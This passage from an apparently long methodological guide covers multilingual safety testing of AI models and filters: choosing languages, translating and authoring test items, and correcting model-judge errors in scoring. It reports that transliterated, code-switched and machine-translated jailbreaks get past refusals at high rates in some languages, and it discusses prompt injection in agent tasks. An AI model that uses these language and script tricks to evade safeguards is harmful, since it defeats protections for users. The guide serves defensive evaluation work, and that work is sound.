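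Specialized filters labeled "multilingual" vary widely in how well they handle other languages. Qwen3Guard lost 3.5 points in Southeast Asian languages, while the smallest PolyGuard lost 15.5. Filters that detect harm well can also raise many false alarms. *Exstill* (2026), by a chip developer, compares the company's own filter with four public ones on 72,229 items in English and five other major languages. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B detected harm best, but on one measure of false alarms it flagged more than twice as many items as the developer's filter, which flagged 9.8%. Llama Guard 4 had the lowest rate, 6.8%, but its F1 was 13 to 15 points below that of the developer's filter in English and even further below in the other languages.

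The alternative is to translate every input into English and run an English filter on the result. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* cites research by Bell and colleagues in which this approach detected toxic language better than multilingual classifiers did, especially in low-resource languages. The paper also warns that jailbreaks can change meaning in translation.

*Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports good results for a detector with a translation step, tested in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi. Its lowest detection rate was 94.3%, for Arabic prompts sent to Mistral 7B, with a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. The delay never exceeded 56 milliseconds. These are the developers' own figures, and some are inconsistent. The paper counts 24,144 correct decisions out of 24,145, which implies one error, but it lists eight. None of the five languages is low-resource, so the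 test provides little evidence about the languages where translation is least reliable.

Whether translation helps depends on how often it preserves the attack. Suppose an English filter catches 95% of attacks that survive translation and 20% of those that don't, and 90% survive (invented numbers). The combined block rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%.

That would be much better than a filter that catches 60% of attacks in the original language, but worse than one that catches 92%. If only half the attacks survived translation, the combined rate would fall to 57.5%.

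Even perfect translation can't raise a filter above its performance in English. The English scores in the Southeast Asian benchmark roughly show that limit. Llama Guard 4 could gain about eight points on the general prompts. On prompts about local taboos, it could rise from 32.4 to 46.0, a score that is still poor.

Translation has further drawbacks as a defense against prompt injection. The system must translate whole web pages and emails, not just short messages, and the agent still reads the original. If the translator is a language model, it may follow the planted instruction instead of translating it. Translation would also remove the contrast between an English attack and a Japanese page, which may help a detector find the attack.

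## Choosing languages and writing equivalent test items

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and no test suite can cover them all. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum is an association of leading AI developers, and its July brief is about testing whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its advice on choosing languages applies equally to other harms.

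### Grounds for including a language

The brief recommends choosing languages by risk. Its criteria are the number of speakers, the variety of language families and scripts, low-resource status, threat activity in a region, and how likely attackers are to exploit weak coverage. It names no languages and sets no cutoffs, so testers have to turn the criteria into a list themselves. Four questions help:

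- **Which languages does the product claim?** Every language in the documentation or marketing belongs in the suite, because buyers will assume that the safety testing covered it.
- **Which languages appear in its traffic?** Logs often contain languages that nobody advertised. They can also undercount some, since language-identification software struggles with short messages and rare languages, and people stop using a product that answers them badly.
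- **Which languages does the underlying model understand?** An attacker can use any of them, even if no customer does. Testers can find them by asking a few dozen harmless questions in each candidate language and checking whether the answers make sense.
- **Which scripts and resource levels are still missing?** A random draw from each missing group can expose failures in languages that nobody had a reason to pick.

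The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers of language testing: full coverage for high-priority languages, basic coverage for some others, and a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages. It recommends a broader selection of languages for jailbreak tests, because attackers can exploit a language that few customers use. The table applies this advice to an invented shopping assistant sold in Indonesia and Malaysia.

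| Reason for inclusion | Languages | Attacks per language | Harmless inputs per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed by the product | English, Indonesian, Malay | 300 | 300 |
| Common in traffic | Javanese, Tamil | 300 | 300 |
| Understood by the model but rare in traffic | 20 languages in various scripts, including Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba | 60 | 20 |

This suite has 4,600 items. The small sets can expose only serious failures, because even if all 60 attacks in a set fail, the true attack success rate could be about 5%. False alarms matter less in languages with few users, but the suite still needs some harmless inputs in those languages to show whether the model understands the language at all.

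The brief also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so that testers can tell whether a failure comes from the model or from a filter around it.

Resource level is only a rough guide to risk. In the benchmark *Minionese*, presented in July 2026, translated attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 96% of the time in Swahili but 75% in Yoruba, which the benchmark places in a lower resource tier. Testers should therefore test at least two languages from each group and avoid treating one language's result as evidence about similar languages.

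### Scripts and mixed languages

A language can also appear in transliteration (a script other than its usual one, such as Latin letters for Hindi) or in code-switched messages. *Minionese* treats form as a separate variable. It starts with 385 harmful English requests and gives each a harmless twin, in which GPT-5.4 replaced the harmful words and human reviewers checked that the structure and length still matched. Each request and twin then appears in four forms:

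- **Standard translation**, produced by Google Translate.
- **Transliteration**, in which software respells the translation in another script.
- **Code-switching**, in which the sentence stays in English except for the words that distinguish the harmful request from its twin.
- **Translationese**, which is text translated into the language, back into English and into the language again, so that it carries more traces of machine translation.

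With 18 languages, the full grid contains

385 requests × 2 versions × 4 forms × 18 languages = 55,440 items.

The benchmark groups the languages into four resource tiers. For each tier, the table shows the share of combinations of language and form in which each of three small open models mostly refused the harmful requests.

| Tier | Languages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
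| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | 31% | 50% | 31% |

Refusals drop sharply between the second and third tiers in all three models. But each of those tiers has only 16 combinations (Llama's refusals fall from 12 to 5), so moving one language to another tier could change this pattern. The fourth tier contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. The paper reports that Aya complied in 95% of the combinations there, which is hard to reconcile with Aya's average attack success rate of about 35% for standard translations in the same tier.

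*Minionese* counts an attack as successful whenever its model judge does not classify the answer as a refusal, so even an irrelevant or useless answer counts as a success. The 98% success rate for Scottish Gaelic on Llama therefore means that Llama seldom refused, but it is weaker evidence of how much harmful help Llama gave.

The effect of form within a single language was often larger than the difference between languages.

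| Attack success rate | Standard translation | Translationese | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, on Llama | 15% | 48% | 99% |
| Korean, on Aya | 14% | 51% | 98% |

Testing Llama only in Devanagari would have missed most of this weakness in Hindi. The suite should therefore record "Hindi, Devanagari" and "Hindi, Latin letters" as separate slices.

For some languages that already use Latin letters, transliterated attacks had success rates near zero. This is poor evidence of safety. The French prompts, for example, were transliterated into Cyrillic, which French speakers don't use, and a model may respond that it can't read such text. Tests for false alarms need only the scripts that people actually use, but attack tests should also include any script the model can read.

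Code-switching succeeded more evenly across tiers than the other forms. On Llama, it succeeded 82% of the time with Yoruba and 85% with Zulu. The benchmark builds these prompts by mechanically translating words inside an English sentence, while bilingual speakers follow their own grammatical habits. If many of a product's users mix languages, such as English and Tagalog, some of them should write the mixed items. The Frontier Model Forum lists dialects as another source of variation.

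### Cutting the grid to an affordable sample

Few testers have the resources to test 55,440 items for each new version of a defense, especially if people have to check the translations. They could reduce the *Minionese* grid by removing the least informative parts first.

| Step | Items left | What the tester loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 55,440 | Nothing |
| Drop translationese | 41,580 | A measure of how much machine-translated wording affects results |
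| Transliterate only the six languages with non-Latin scripts, and drop code-switching for English | 31,570 | Attacks in unusual scripts, such as French in Cyrillic |
| Draw 100 of the 385 pairs at random | 8,200 | Precision and some rare failures |

The last step, testing only 100 randomly chosen requests out of the 385 harmful ones, saves the most. But for an attack success rate of 10%, it widens the 95% margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 6. It can also miss failures that affect only a few requests. If eight of the 385 requests succeed in Korean, a random sample of 100 will miss all eight about 9% of the time.

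Using the same 100 pairs in every combination of language and form makes languages easy to compare, but never tests the other 285. A compromise is to use 40 pairs in every combination and fill the other 60 places with a new random draw for each. With 41 combinations, each of the remaining 345 pairs would then appear about seven times. Only the 40 shared pairs would allow a direct comparison of identical requests. Most pairings of a request with a language would also go untested, which matters because Zhang and colleagues found that some requests are unusually hard to handle safely in just one language.

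It is usually better to cut requests than languages, because a smaller sample of Turkish requests still provides an estimate for Turkish, though a less precise one.

Prompt-injection suites grow faster as languages are added, because the attack, the document and the user's task can each be in a different language. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests which of two instructions a model follows when they have different priorities. Its six languages give 36 ordered pairs, and its benchmark has 78,894 items. Using 18 languages for the attack, document and task would give 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832 combinations. Mixing each language only with English reduces this to 120, but omits cases such as a Korean instruction in a Japanese web page.

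### Four ways to produce items

Machine translation is the cheapest method, but well-aligned models often refuse to translate the harmful text that safety tests contain. *How I Aligned Your Model* gets around this with templates. A model replaces the harmful words in a request with a labeled gap, translates the now harmless sentence, and fills the gap in the target language. Filling the gap with something innocent instead produces a harmless version of the same request. Confidentiality is another concern for the most dangerous subjects. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every translator, translation service and annotation platform is another place from which test items could leak.

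In corrected translation, fluent speakers compare a machine translation with the original and correct it. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used this method to build CompositeHarm. They took 280 English prompts, half built around adversarial tricks and half around harmful situations, and translated them into Hindi, Assamese, Marathi, Kannada and Gujarati with an open translation model. Student reviewers then checked whether the meaning was accurate, the wording suited the culture, and the adversarial trick had survived. Averaged over three models, the attack success rate was 4.7% in English, 6.1% in Hindi and about 22% in Gujarati.

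Carefully correcting a translation can't fix a test item that doesn't work in English. In CompositeHarm, 56.0% of the English responses were neither refusals nor harmful. The share was the same in Gujarati and lower in Hindi, at 50.1%. Half the prompts came from MM-SafetyBench, a multimodal test set, and these mostly drew confused or off-topic responses. This is a more likely explanation than a breakdown of safety across languages, which is how Shukla and colleagues interpret the large share in Indian languages. A trial run in English would have revealed the problem before anyone translated the prompts.

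Cultural adaptation goes further by changing an item's content to suit the place. For each language, *How I Aligned Your Model* has a model compile a card of local groups, organizations, events and institutions, then fills its templates with entries from that card where they fit. *IndicSafe* (2026) instead starts with prompts based on social and political harms in South Asia, which native speakers translate into 12 Indic languages. This allows comparison across those languages without starting from harms chosen for an American or British audience.

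In native authorship, a speaker of the language writes the test items directly in it. *Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) presents ChiSafe-PAS, a set of 1,897 Chinese prompts about self-harm and violence, drugs, fraud and political satire, all written by one native speaker. Many use disguises that depend on Chinese writing and internet culture, such as splitting a character into its components, substituting a character that sounds the same, or using underground slang. Translating English prompts would not produce these disguises. The labels show whether a model should refuse a prompt, redirect the user (for example, to professional support), or answer because the prompt is harmless.

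ChiSafe-PAS also shows the drawbacks of this approach. One undergraduate wrote all the prompts, and although they know Chinese internet culture well, they can't represent every region or generation. A second person reviewed the labels but didn't assign their own independently, so nobody can calculate how far annotators agree. Of the 1,897 prompts, 353 still lack complete labels, and all 353 are about self-harm and violence. None of the 501 drug prompts is a harmless message that a model should answer, so the set can't measure false alarms on that subject. Zaghouani and colleagues have not yet tested any models on the set.

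A cheaper method is to have models draft the items and native speakers select them. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten country-language pairs, including South Korea with Korean and the United Arab Emirates with Arabic. The benchmark has 4,500 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 everyday requests that contain a culturally sensitive detail, such as a gift that suggests death. The jailbreak prompts cover 25 kinds of harm used in every country and another 25 specific to each one. Models with web search proposed the local harms and drafted requests. Two native speakers per country, each with at least 15 years' residence there, then rejected unnatural or harmless drafts and ranked the rest. Finally, an attacking model disguised each request until it got past a target model, and repeated this for three targets.

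### Checking the translations

Back-translation is a common first check. A second program, preferably from a different developer, translates the item back into English, and the tester compares the result with the original. This catches plain errors of meaning, such as the MultiJail item in which a request about stealing a car became one about warming it up. It is worse at catching unnatural wording. If one program translates "spill the beans" word for word into Thai and another translates it word for word back, the English matches the original even though the Thai has lost the idiom's meaning. A capable translation program may also correct a garbled sentence and so hide the fault.

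The back-translated text should serve only for comparison. The translationese results in *Minionese* show that further rounds of translation can change an attack success rate by more than 30 points, so text from a second round is effectively a different test.

Model judges can also compare the two versions directly, as in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. Between 86.5% and 100% of the translations passed, depending on the judge and the set of requests, so at worst about one in seven failed. The researchers also used a second translator to see whether their findings depended on the first. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) cautions that such automatic screening is quality control and does not verify that two versions mean the same thing.

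Automatic checks work best alongside human ones. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Claude Opus to translate 199 harmful prompts into five Indic languages and software to score every translation for quality. Native speakers then checked a small sample in each language for accuracy, fluency, cultural relevance and preservation of harmful intent. Harmful intent needs its own check because a fluent translation can score well even if it is no longer a harmful request.

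The harmless version of each harmful item also needs checking. When native or fluent speakers reviewed items from *How I Aligned Your Model* in 11 languages, they agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often disagreed with a harmless label because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. If a third of the "harmless" items are questionable, many refusals counted as false alarms may be reasonable.

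Testers should repair bad translations where they can. Discarding them, as Marx and Dunaiski did, leaves mostly requests that are easy to translate. It can also remove a whole type of text in one language, such as the long policy documents that translated poorly into Hausa.

### How a bad translation changes the result

The same translation error can affect a test of a model's refusals and a test of a filter differently.

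| Effect of the translation | Result for a model's refusals | Result for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| It garbles the request | The model can't follow it, so the attack fails and the model looks safer | Unpredictable |
| It removes the harmful meaning | The model gives a harmless answer and looks safer, unless the scorer counts every non-refusal as a success | The filter rightly lets the text through, but the suite records a missed attack |
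| It leaves stilted wording | Unpredictable, although translationese often made attacks more successful in *Minionese* | A filter trained on machine-translated attacks may recognize the style and look better than it is |

A model that would otherwise fail can therefore pass if garbled attacks stay in the total. But in MultiJail, Zhang and colleagues found that badly translated prompts tended to make models look less safe. On their measure of how much harder a prompt is to handle safely in a particular language, poor translations averaged 0.58 and good ones 0.13. Because bad translations can shift the score in either direction, a tester can't correct for them by adding a fixed allowance.

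### Models that seem safe because they fail to answer

Even a well-written item gives a misleading result if the model can't understand it, a problem Choi and colleagues call "comprehension-masked safety". They tested ten leading international models and 27 models specialized for local languages, and counted irrelevant or incoherent answers separately from refusals. The international models almost always engaged with the request, but many of the local models did not.

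| Local model | Language | Attack succeeded | Irrelevant or incoherent answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | French | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Teuken-7B | German | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% |
| Param2-17B | Hindi | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B | Hindi | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

In Hindi, Sarvam refused nearly two-thirds of the requests and Param2 refused almost none, yet Param2 looks safer if attack success is the only measure.

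Local models with fewer successful attacks tended to give more irrelevant answers (correlation −0.81), partly because an answer can't be counted as both irrelevant and a successful attack. There were exceptions, such as Sarvam. Still, of the seven local models with attack success below 35%, four gave more irrelevant answers than refusals.

Harmless items can reveal when a model resists attacks only because it doesn't understand them. CroissantLLM gave relevant answers to only 25% of the benchmark's everyday requests, a clear sign that its low attack success rate is little evidence of safety. Param2 gave relevant answers to 92%, so short, simple questions would have suggested that it understood Hindi well enough. Detecting a case like Param2 requires harmless items with the same length and structure as the jailbreak prompts.

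### The same request or a local one

The main advantage of translated items is that the request stays the same. If a filter blocks 95% of a set of attacks in English and 80% of the same attacks in Turkish, and Turkish speakers have confirmed the translations, the language is the most likely reason for the gap. If the requests differed between languages, they could also explain the gap.

In *XL-SafetyBench*, attacks on the ten international models succeeded on average 34.5% of the time in the US set and 57.0% in the UAE set. The two sets contain different requests, each in only one language, so the gap doesn't show that the models are weaker in Arabic. For the cultural part of the benchmark, Choi and colleagues isolated the effect of language in seven countries by giving models the same scenarios in English and in the local language. On average, models detected the sensitive detail about 47.5%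 of the time in either language. They did slightly better in the local language for France, Germany and Spain, and slightly better in English for India, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye.

Translated items cover a narrower range of harms, since they include only those in the English suite. A scam based on *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that many Korean tenants pay instead of rent, is unlikely to appear in an English suite. Local conditions can also change how dangerous an answer is. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on access to biological materials, where information that seems low-risk elsewhere could be a real help to an attacker.

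Accurate translation doesn't guarantee equivalent test items. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 perfectly translated prompts that had unusually large language gaps. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of the prompts. Some of these prompts mentioned things specific to another country, such as US Social Security numbers, and others sounded less threatening or more formal than in English.

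Native items may also overlap less with the models' training data. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones, so if a model was trained on the English items, the translated versions may no longer be a fair test.

There is only weak evidence that local items are harder for a defense. In *XL-SafetyBench*, attacks about country-specific harms succeeded 45.3% of the time and attacks about shared harms 44.2%. The benchmark's design probably narrowed this gap, since every request was about local circumstances to some extent and every attack had already succeeded against a target model. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, localized prompts succeeded less often than translated ones against most of the leading models.

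The better argument for local items is that they reveal different failures. *How I Aligned Your Model* filled the same template with either local or generic content, and the two versions succeeded about equally often. But only 40–45% of the behaviors that either version elicited appeared with both, and about 45% of the rest appeared only with local content. A suite of translated items alone would therefore have missed roughly a quarter of the failures.

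### Which claim each kind of item supports

The method of writing the items limits what a tester can conclude from a good result.

| Kind of item | Claim that a good result supports | Claim that it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation without human checks | A quick screen found no obvious collapse in this language | The defense works in this language |
| Corrected translation | The defense handles these requests about as well as in English | The defense handles harms specific to the country |
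| Cultural adaptation | The defense handles these types of request with local names and institutions | Any remaining gap from English is due to language alone |
| Native authorship | The defense handles the local harms and disguises that the authors included | The defense performs as well as it does in English |

If a machine-translated attack gets a clearly harmful answer, the defense has a real weakness, however clumsy the wording. An attack may fail only because the translation was bad, though, so a fluent speaker has to read at least a sample of the translated attacks before the result can count as a pass.

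For each language a developer says its product supports, a test suite needs both corrected translations and native items, scored separately. Suppose a filter blocks 97% of 200 translated attacks in Indonesian but only 70% of 100 native ones (invented numbers). The combined block rate of 88% would hide that the filter handles familiar requests well in Indonesian but misses nearly a third of the local ones.

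## Scoring responses in every language

A suite with 300 Telugu prompts still fails to test Telugu if its scorer can't tell a harmful Telugu answer from a safe one. Filters mostly avoid this problem because they return a decision. A model returns text, which a model judge has to interpret in most suites. If the judge misses more harmful answers in Telugu than in English, the tested model will look safer in Telugu than it is.

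### The safety institutes' multilingual exercise

The fullest public check of a judge across languages is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint test by safety institutes. Singapore led it, with institutes or government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They had run the tests by February 2025 and published a full report by that June. The current version dates from January 2026.

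The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated 699 prompts from three public sets, producing over 6,000 new translations. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and jailbreaking. They used a third model to label whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Speakers of each language then labeled the responses, and the published results use their labels instead of the model's.

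On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Results in other languages stayed within about 10–15% of English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and only about 50% of responses were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. In the Korean team's tests, 98 jailbreak items worked only in Korean and 29 worked only in English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

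The judge disagreed with the human labels more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reported in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, its summary of the exercise, that the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages until people reviewed them. A tester without human labels would therefore have had little warning. The amount of training data would not have predicted the order of the languages either, since Japanese has the highest figure despite being a high-resource language.

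These percentages are not rates of missed harm. The French team says that the judge and the humans agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases and differed more often over what counted as a refusal, so the 8.3% apparently includes both kinds of disagreement. The Japanese team published the underlying counts that separate the two kinds for 400 responses from each model.

| Japanese responses to AILuminate prompts | First model | Second model |
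|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to humans | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable, according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Share of unacceptable responses the judge caught | 51% | 37% |
| Acceptable responses the judge called unacceptable | 0 | 0 |
| Share of refusals the judge recognized | 44% | 67% |

The judge missed about half of the first model's unacceptable responses and nearly two-thirds of the second's. Yet it agreed with the humans about acceptability in 95% of the second model's cases (381 of 400). When most responses are safe, a judge that nearly always answers "safe" will agree with people most of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found the same inflated agreement in other multilingual tests. A tester should therefore check what share of harmful responses the judge caught in each language.

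Even these counts may overstate the judge's accuracy. The Japanese annotators could see its verdicts while they worked, which may have biased their labels toward those verdicts.

### What the judge got wrong

The most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The judge often treated the warning as enough. In one Telugu case, a model gave step-by-step instructions for running a deceptive advertising campaign and added a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the response because of that section.

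The annotation guidelines caused part of the trouble. The Cantonese annotator questioned them because they allowed a response that gave enabling details along with a disclaimer. Other annotators rejected similar responses. A suite's instructions need to settle whether such responses are acceptable before labeling starts, or the languages will end up with different definitions of harm.

Other errors came from how people refuse in different languages. Farsi refusals often explain before declining, and the judge missed them unless the refusal came at the very start. French, Korean and Japanese responses also tended to avoid a blunt "no", which speakers may find impolite. For some jailbreak items, the judge had to check whether the response contained a particular word. In Malay, it missed a response that discussed the forbidden concept without using that word.

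The exercise was limited to a single run per language, although repeated trial runs in a few languages gave consistent results. Some languages had only one annotator. The four Korean annotators often disagreed, and the same annotator sometimes changed a label on a second reading. The Cantonese and Farsi tests used only part of the prompt set. Both models date from 2024, so their acceptability rates are weak evidence about current systems.

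More recent judges also vary in accuracy across languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two safety classifiers with human labels on responses to 50 harmful prompts per language. Qwen Guard matched the human labels on every Korean response but only 70% of the Swahili ones, while Gemma Guard matched them on 88% of the Korean responses and 64% of the Swahili ones. The humans read all the responses in Korean translation, so some of the Swahili errors may come from the translation. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a broader review of research on judges, describes one study with very low agreement in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, and several others that never compared their judge with people.

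### Scoring agents

The institutes' next exercise tested AI agents. Their network, since renamed the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, first published a page on the exercise in July 2025. The page is titled *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

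For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but exposed the agent to a planted instruction, and some were harmless but easy to carry out unsafely. Two judges read the full record of each agent's actions and marked it pass or fail.

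One judge disagreed with the humans in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The rates are higher than for chat responses, perhaps because a record of actions is harder to assess. This time the institutes also kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet, which may have exposed more disagreements.

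The Mandarin team reports higher figures, up to 65% for one judge on information leaks. It attributes them partly to including runs that humans marked as impossible to assess, which the overall comparison leaves out.

The judges were usually more lenient than people, though in Mandarin both were stricter. The direction of the error also depended on the task. The Japanese team compared one judge's pass rates with human ones for the stronger agent:

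| Task | English, humans | English, judge | Japanese, humans | Japanese, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious | 49% | 66% | 44% | 58% |
| Harmless, with a planted instruction | 66% | 26% | 58% | 29% |

On prompt injection, the humans found the agent safer in English, while the judge found it slightly safer in Japanese. Each figure covers only 38 tasks, so the judge's difference is a single task. Still, anyone relying on the judge would have missed the eight-point gap the humans found between the languages. Averaging over both kinds of task would also have hidden much of the judge's error, because it was too lenient on one kind and too strict on the other.

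### How judge errors distort a comparison

Two rates describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful. Specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe. Together they determine the harmful-response rate that the judge will report, apart from chance:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

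In a hypothetical example, 20% of a model's responses are harmful in both English and Swahili. The judge's specificity is 98% in both languages, but its sensitivity is 90% in English and 60% in Swahili.

- English: 0.9 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 18% + 1.6% = 19.6%.
- Swahili: 0.6 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 12% + 1.6% = 13.6%.

The model is equally dangerous in both languages but looks six points safer in Swahili, where the judge is worse.

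False alarms by the judge raise the score instead. If its specificity in Swahili were 90%, it would report 12% + 8% = 20%, which is correct, but it would have mislabeled 16% of the responses. A plausible total is therefore no evidence that the judge can read the language, and a developer who used its labels to find and fix failures would miss some and try to fix responses that were fine.

### Correcting the score from human labels

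The equation can be turned around to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The formula comes from a 1978 method for imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the test and the human labels.

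To continue the example, suppose the judge scores 1,000 responses in each language. Fluent speakers label a separate set of 100 harmful and 100 safe responses in each language, and the tester counts how many of these the judge gets right.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses the judge caught | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Safe responses the judge accepted | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
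| Observed harmful rate | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| Corrected harmful rate | 20% | 20% |
| 95% confidence interval | 15–24% | 12–26% |

The correction removes the false gap but makes the Swahili estimate less certain, because dividing by 0.58 (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) magnifies sampling error. If the judge were close to guessing, the divisor would be close to zero and no formula could reliably correct the scores, so people would have to label the responses.

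The human labels must come from the language being scored. Applying the English error rates to the Swahili score would give (13.6% − 2%) ÷ 0.88 = 13.2%, slightly further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the equivalent mistake between models, where a tester measures a judge's errors on one model's answers and applies them to another's. In one case, this reversed the comparison between the models, with high apparent confidence.

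The Japanese counts show the same risk on a smaller scale. The judge's sensitivity on the first model was 51%. Correcting the second model's score with that rate gives 5.4% unacceptable responses, while the humans found 7.5%. The second model gave only 30 unacceptable responses, so the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, but it is a reason to recheck the judge whenever the model under test changes.

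Finding enough harmful responses is the hardest part. If 2% of a model's responses are harmful, a random sample of 200 will contain about four, far too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, had only three human-labeled examples of one kind for one catalog, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Testers can add harmful responses from a weaker model, but those may be easier or harder for the judge to recognize.

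Another method avoids estimating sensitivity. The tester has speakers label a random sample of the responses the judge flagged and another of those it didn't, all from the run being scored. Suppose that in Swahili they find harm in 88 of 100 flagged responses and 19 of 200 unflagged ones (also invented). The judge flagged 13.6% of all responses, so the estimate is

0.136 × 88% + 0.864 × 9.5% = 12.0% + 8.2% = 20.2%.

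This is simple, and it directs attention to the unflagged responses, where the missed harm is. But a tester can't reuse the two percentages in a later run, because they depend on how often the model misbehaves. Calculating sensitivity from the pooled samples would also be wrong, because flagged responses are overrepresented in them.

In one example from Lee and colleagues, with an observed rate of 30%, sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 70%, it takes about 200 human labels to bring the confidence interval below ten percentage points, even with an unlimited number of judged responses. At 200 labels per language, 25 languages would require about 5,000, so a tester may prefer to have people score the smallest slices completely and skip the judge.

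### Four labels for each response

A multilingual test needs more categories than "harmful" and "not harmful". In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, four small models had to answer harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi. An automated audit classed only 40.0% of the non-harmful answers as genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either cited trouble with the language or were generic, confused or incoherent. The institutes added a "not applicable" label partway through their first exercise for similar reasons, and recommended more categories in future.

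Four labels are enough for most suites: harmful answer, unusable output, refusal and safe answer. Three questions, asked in this order, assign them:

1. **Does any part of the response give harmful help?** If so, it is a harmful answer, even if it opens with a warning, switches language or is surrounded by nonsense.
2. **Did the model understand the request and write something a fluent reader can follow?** If not, the output is unusable. This covers gibberish, replies to a different question, repetition of the prompt, and text that breaks off before answering.
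3. **Does the response decline the request?** If so, it is a refusal, whether blunt or polite. Otherwise it is a safe answer, such as general information or a legal alternative.

A reply saying that the model doesn't understand Telugu should also be scored as unusable output. The institutes' Telugu annotator argued that this would be the most appropriate response from a model nobody had properly tested in the language. The reply is harmless, but it shouldn't count as a refusal because it doesn't show that the model recognized a dangerous request.

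All four shares should be calculated from the total number of responses, so that nobody can improve a score by discarding gibberish. The same labels work for harmless prompts. For these, a refusal is a false alarm, and unusable output shows that the model can't cope with the language, as *XL-SafetyBench* found for several local models.

Testers need to record the language of each response separately from its safety, noting whether it is in the expected language, another language or a mixture. One of the two models in the first exercise answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and one answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. An English answer containing dangerous instructions is still harmful to a Telugu speaker who can read or translate it.

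The field also affects what a tester can conclude about the judge. If three-quarters of the "Telugu" responses are in English, the judge's accuracy on them mostly reflects its accuracy in English. When the next version of the model answers in Telugu, the tester has to measure the judge's errors again.

Agents can also fail for technical reasons. In the Farsi study, agents often began harmful tasks and then had trouble using the tools. They finished tasks in English that they only partly completed in Farsi. Scorers should count such an attempt as harmful, because a more capable agent might succeed, and note the technical failure separately. If the agent broke down before deciding whether to do the harmful part, the output is unusable.

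Judges may be more accurate on some labels than others. In an audit of 185 responses, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* found that two judges agreed with people more on refusals than on harmful compliance. The Japanese counts don't show a consistent pattern, since the judge correctly labelled only 44% of the first model's refusals. Error rates therefore have to be measured for each label as well as each language.

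### Choosing and checking the judge

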